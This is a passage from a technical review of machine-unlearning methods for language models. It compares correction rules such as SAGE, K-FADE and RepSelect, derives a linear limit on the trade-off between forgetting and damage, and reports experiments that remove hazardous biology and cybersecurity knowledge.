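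Khan and Sohel found larger effects when they rounded separate LoRA adapters to 4 bits. Accuracy on the forget set rose from 2.8 to 26.2 per cent after gradient ascent and from 0.8 to 15.1 per cent after GradDiff. The effect did not appear when they merged the adapters into the model before 4-bit rounding, so it may not apply to SAGE, which changes the full weights. Their 8-bit test gave zero accuracy even for models that had not unlearned, so it probably damaged the models' answers in general and does not support their conclusion that 8-bit rounding is harmless.

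A developer can check the risk from rounding without further training. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring the share of edited weights that round to a different value after unlearning. In its tests, this share was larger when updates were concentrated in a few layers than when they were spread thinly over the model. Computing the share before and after SAGE would show whether the filter and the rescaling together leave more or fewer changes that survive rounding. The developer would still need to test the rounded model's answers, since a few changed weights may matter more than many others.

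## The correction rules compared on one example, and the limit set by overlap

SAGE, PerTA, KUDA and the other methods all try to reduce an update's effect on retained text, but they act at different stages and use different statistics. The table compares them with simply weakening the whole update and with K-FADE, which *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) derives from a limit on how much the model's outputs may change. The last column describes each method's effect along an input direction that retained text uses strongly.

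| Method | What it changes | Statistic | Along a high-energy retained direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weakening | Finished update | None | Shrinks the update as much as elsewhere |
| SAGE | Finished update | Energy σ² of retained inputs | Shrinks the update to 1/(1 + λσ²) |
| PerTA | Finished task vector | Forget and retain gradients of each weight | No special treatment; scales single weights |
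| Unmerge | Finished weight difference | Overlap of forget and retained input directions | Subtracts less |
| KUDA | Each training step | Energy of retained inputs | Blocks any change |
| UUE | An added matrix, in one calculation | Energy of retained inputs | Blocks any change |
| GU, GRU | Each training step | Gradient of the retained loss | Allows changes that do not raise the retained loss |
| Spectral Unlearning | Each training step | Singular directions of the step itself | No special treatment |
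| RepSelect | Summed forget gradient, before a single step | Singular values of the forget or retain gradient | Damps the update if that gradient is also strong there |
| K-FADE | Each of a few steps | Inputs and output gradients on retained text | Divides by an estimate of how sensitive outputs are |

GU's projection is close to PCGrad, a multi-task learning method that *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) analyses. PCGrad adds the retain gradient to the projected forget gradient. With a retain gradient of (1, 2) and a forget gradient of (6, −8), the projection gives (8, −4) and the sum is (9, −2). The inner product of this sum with the retain gradient is 9 − 4 = 5, so a small step lowers the retained loss, although the second weight moves the wrong way for that loss. The paper's own method, SAGO, provably stays closer to the retain gradient than PCGrad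 does when both gradients have equal weight. However, closeness to the retain gradient does not measure how much a step forgets, so a fair comparison has to relate the damage to the forgetting.

### Four corrections of the same update

In the running example, the retained inputs are (10, 0) and (0, 1), the forget token is (0.6, 0.8) and the source update is (1, 3). A developer can rescale an update after correcting it, which multiplies the retained response and the squared forget response by the same number. Their ratio therefore measures the quality of the update's direction.

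| Correction | Update before rescaling | Retained response | Squared forget response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 109 | 9 | 12.1 |
| Plain scaling by a half | (0.5, 1.5) | 27.3 | 2.25 | 12.1 |
| SAGE, λ = 0.1 | (0.091, 2.727) | 8.26 | 5.00 | 1.65 |
| Hard projection of the first direction | (0, 3) | 9 | 5.76 | 1.56 |
| Division by retained energy | (0.01, 3) | 9.01 | 5.79 | 1.56 |

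Plain scaling cannot improve the ratio. The other three corrections reduce it by a factor of more than seven, and their results are similar because each removes most of the first entry.

SAGE comes last of the three only because λ is small here. At the default λ of 5, with both directions kept, the ratio would be 1.556, because a large λ makes the filter almost the same as dividing by retained energy.

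### The lowest possible ratio

No rule can reduce the ratio without limit. Let f be the forget input and d an update to a module with one output, both written as columns, and let C = XᵀX be the Gram matrix of the retained inputs. Suppose that every direction has some retained energy, so that C has an inverse. The forget response is a sum over the retained directions:

f·d = Σᵢ (f·vᵢ)(vᵢ·d) = Σᵢ [(f·vᵢ)/σᵢ] [σᵢ(vᵢ·d)]

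By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of a sum of products is at most the product of the two sums of squares. Therefore

(f·d)² ≤ [Σᵢ (f·vᵢ)²/σᵢ²] [Σᵢ σᵢ²(vᵢ·d)²] = (fᵀC⁻¹f)(dᵀCd)

The last factor, dᵀCd, is the retained response. Rearranging gives

retained response / squared forget response ≥ 1/(fᵀC⁻¹f)

For a module with several outputs, the same inequality holds for each column of the update, and adding the columns gives the same limit.

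In the example, fᵀC⁻¹f = 0.36/100 + 0.64/1 = 0.6436, so the ratio cannot fall below 1.554. Hard projection and division by energy are within 1 per cent of this limit. The update that reaches it is proportional to C⁻¹f. When rescaled to a forget response of 3.0, this update is (0.028, 3.73) and its retained response is 14.0.

The limit depends on how the forget input is spread over the retained directions. If part of it lies in a weak direction, the model can forget it with little side effect on retained inputs. If the forget token were (1, 0), it would lie entirely in the strong direction, and the limit would be 100.

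| Correction, forget token (1, 0) | Update before rescaling | Forget response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 3) | 1 | 109 |
| SAGE, λ = 0.1 | (0.091, 2.727) | 0.091 | 1,000 |
| Hard projection | (0, 3) | 0 | – |
| Division by retained energy | (0.01, 3) | 0.01 | 90,100 |
| Best possible | (1, 0) | 1 | 100 |

All three corrections now do worse than no correction, and hard projection removes all of the forgetting, as in UUE's impossible case. The best update deletes the second entry, because that entry damages retained text without moving the forget token. None of the three corrections can produce this update because they use only retained text.

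A developer could find the best possible direction by dividing the forget gradient, instead of the finished update, by the retained energies. With one output, the gradient for a single forget token is proportional to f, so the division gives C⁻¹f, which is that direction. RepSelect's recommended variant applies this idea to the gradient of the whole forget set.

A forget set can contain both kinds of token. If (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) must each move by 3.0, the only update that works is (3, 1.5), which gives a retained response of 902. Moving only the first token gives a retained response of 14. A single forget example that overlaps heavily with retained text can therefore account for nearly all the damage.

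This is a linear calculation for one module with fixed inputs, and it does not prove that a language model must suffer a given amount of damage. The model may forget through another module, where the same texts overlap less. Forgetting may also need only a small change in a module's output, as SAGE's results suggest. Because C comes from a sample, the measured limit is zero if part of the forget input lies in a direction absent from the sample, but other text whose outputs should stay intact may have a component in that direction.

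### Gauss-Newton unlearning

K-FADE applies the same reasoning to all the weights it trains, and it measures damage by the model's predictions. McKinney and colleagues look for the small weight change s that raises the forget loss the most for a given KL divergence between the old and new predictions on retained text. Before any change this divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so it has no first-order term. For a small s it is approximately

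½ sᵀHs

where H is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which describes how sensitive the predictions are to each combination of weights. If g is the gradient of the forget loss, the best direction is H⁻¹g. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument carries over with H in place of C and g in place of f, so the divergence per squared rise in forget loss is at least 1/(2gᵀH⁻¹g), as long as the step is small enough for both approximations to hold.

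H has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it far too large to store. K-FADE therefore uses an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). K-FAC treats different weight matrices as independent, and within each matrix it assumes that inputs and output gradients are independent too. It then needs only two small matrices for each weight matrix: A, the average of xᵀx over retained inputs, and S, the average product of output gradients. If G is the forget gradient for that matrix, the update is

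Δ ∝ A⁻¹ G S⁻¹

Sondej and colleagues reached the same formula for RepSelect's recommended variant.

K-FADE adds a small damping constant to H before inverting it, because some energies are so small that dividing by them would make the step unstable. SAGE's factor can be written as (1/λ)/(1/λ + σ²), so SAGE also divides by energy with damping 1/λ, apart from a constant that rescaling removes. But SAGE does this only for inputs, only in the directions it keeps, and only after unlearning has finished.

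To remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr, McKinney and colleagues took four steps on biology text and four on cybersecurity text. They changed feed-forward matrices in layers 3 to 6 and recomputed A and S before each step. They compared the resulting model with released models unlearned by RMU and by ELM, which steers a model towards harmless, fluent answers. The KL divergence in the table is the average per token over answers to 30,000 general instructions.

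| Model | Hazardous biology (%) | Hazardous cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3 | 44.7 | 58.4 | 7.20 | 0 |
| ELM | 29.8 | 27.3 | 56.7 | 6.86 | 0.067 |
| RMU | 30.4 | 27.1 | 57.5 | 6.71 | 0.053 |
| K-FADE | 30.1 | 27.7 | 57.2 | 6.91 | 0.029 |

Forgetting was almost equal, but K-FADE changed the general answers 45 per cent less than RMU did. ELM changed nearly all answers a little and often responded to simple C programs with irrelevant text. RMU and K-FADE changed a few answers drastically, producing gibberish on topics such as viruses and hacking.

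On TOFU, K-FADE needed only a single step on Llama-2-7B. With 10 per cent of the authors removed, it reached a forget quality of 0.85, compared with 0.02 for SimNPO, and a model utility of 0.57, compared with 0.61 for a retrained model. It still did heavy damage close to the target, as ROUGE on the retained authors was only 0.52, compared with 0.98 after retraining. For each method, McKinney and colleagues chose the run with the highest product of forget quality and utility, which a developer without a retrained model could not do.

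An ablation on the smaller Phi-1.5 shows that it matters to work with whole directions rather than individual weights. When McKinney and colleagues replaced K-FAC with a diagonal approximation, which treats every weight separately, reaching a high forget quality reduced utility much more. Estimating H on the forget set as well as the retain set generally made the updates less selective.

The more accurate version of K-FAC took about as long to compute as retraining on the TOFU data, though a developer can reuse the result for later requests. After unlearning with K-FADE, 200 steps of fine-tuning on related biology text brought back most of the hazardous knowledge. Adding the saved unlearning update to the fine-tuned model suppressed much of it again, which could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its model but keeps the weights. So dividing by retained energies is not enough to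 make forgetting durable, even though RepSelect uses a closely related rule.

### Experiments that vary the overlap

If the linear limit is a useful guide to real models, unlearning should become more selective when forget and retained material overlap less. *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) tests this by changing the text a model learns from. When passages mixed facts to forget with facts to keep, unlearning removed both at a similar rate. The researchers then rewrote the passages to separate the two kinds of fact, trained models on the new text, and unlearned the same facts with the same six configurations. Unlearning became more effective, but the rewriting may also have changed how well the models learned each fact, so reduced overlap may not explain the whole improvement.

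Other experiments keep the texts fixed and vary how much of the retained geometry is protected from the edit. Ronchetti tried this with an edit that needs no training. The edit finds the main input directions of hazardous text and makes the weight matrix stop responding to them, except where they lie in the protected directions of harmless text. The table gives percentage accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions and then on MMLU.

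| Energy protected | Gemma-3-4B | Granite-4.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 41.1 / 57.1 | 38.4 / 52.4 |
| 90% | 35.0 / 49.6 | 28.7 / 35.0 |
| 95% | 39.1 / 54.6 | 31.5 / 41.1 |
| 99% | 40.1 / 56.5 | 36.0 / 47.9 |

Protecting more energy restored general ability but also brought back hazardous knowledge. On Granite, the edit lowered MMLU by 1.6 to 1.9 points for each point of hazardous accuracy it removed at every setting, so stronger protection mostly made the edit weaker. On Gemma, the ratio was 1.2 at the two lower settings and 0.6 at the highest, where the edit removed only one point of hazardous accuracy. This is only an indirect test of the limit, because the same threshold also sets how many hazardous directions the edit removes, and MMLU covers far more than the protected questions.

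ReGLU has a similar setting, the constant b, and a larger b makes its starting directions avoid retained outputs more strongly. Xiao and colleagues, who developed ReGLU, found that accuracy on hazardous cybersecurity questions fell from 44.5 to 30.1 per cent with b at 0.3, but only to 38.2 per cent at 0.1 and 42.6 per cent at 0.7. They attribute the smaller drop at 0.1 to too much weight on the forget outputs, which makes the starting directions less stable.

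Overlap can also come from the prompt. The benchmark *BLUR* (2025) combines forget and retain questions in one query, and models unlearned with common methods answer the retain question poorly. Another *BLUR* test replaces one wrong option in each MMLU question with a frequent term from the forget set. Accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 per cent with RMU but rose slightly, from 57.8 to 58.5 per cent, with gradient ascent. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of forgotten terms, which can make the new option easier to rule out, whereas RMU disturbs the activations of any text that contains such a term.

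Overlap within the forget set may affect forgetting too. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored how strongly each fact was connected to others. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often. After gradient ascent with a KL penalty, these facts were less likely to survive than others, in all eight combinations of domain and model. The average correlations were weak (−0.14 to −0.25), and the study did not vary the connections. The negative correlation fits the linear model, in which an update for one forget input also affects others that share its directions.

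### Equal forgetting or equal disruption

Researchers who compare methods must hold something constant. Zhang and colleagues match SAGE's forgetting to the source update's and compare retention, while Sondej and colleagues limit the disruption and compare forgetting. In the linear example, both approaches give the same ranking, because the retained response always grows with the square of the forget response. Real trade-offs have other shapes and can cross, as in this invented case:

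| Target knowledge removed | Damage from method A | Damage from method B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 |
| 80% | 20 | 9 |

If both methods must remove 80 per cent of the target, B does less than half as much damage as A. A developer who has to remove dangerous knowledge needs this comparison. One who cannot accept a visible loss of quality needs to know how much each method removes within a limit on damage. If the damage may not exceed 4, A removes more than half of the target and B only a fifth.

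RMU's results show how much the choice of comparison may matter. In the equal-forgetting comparison by McKinney and colleagues, RMU halved accuracy on hazardous biology while lowering MMLU by less than one point. Under the disruption limit set by Sondej and colleagues, it lowered the probability of correct biology answers only from 16.0 to 15.9 per cent. The two tests used different models and measures, so they do not prove that changing the comparison reverses the result. In some runs, the automatic tuning also chose such a small learning rate that RMU never reached the disruption limit.

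The measure of disruption can also change the ranking. In the K-FADE comparison, RMU did better than ELM on MMLU and KL divergence but worse on MT-Bench. Sondej and colleagues limited disruption on Wikipedia text. At the loosest limit they tried, RepSelect's MMLU accuracy fell to 49 per cent, while the baselines still scored between 68 and 72. Models held to the same limit had therefore lost very different amounts of general knowledge.

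Which method scores better can also depend on when researchers measure forgetting. For Qwen3.5-9B under the same disruption limit, the probability of harmful answers about animal abuse was 3.4 per cent after RMU and 9.0 per cent after RepSelect. After Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned both unlearned models on similar text, the probability was lower for the RepSelect model.

Reporting the whole trade-off avoids choosing one matching point. This takes little compute for RepSelect, because a developer can save its single update and test it at several strengths without repeating the unlearning. Varying α allows the same kind of test for SAGE.
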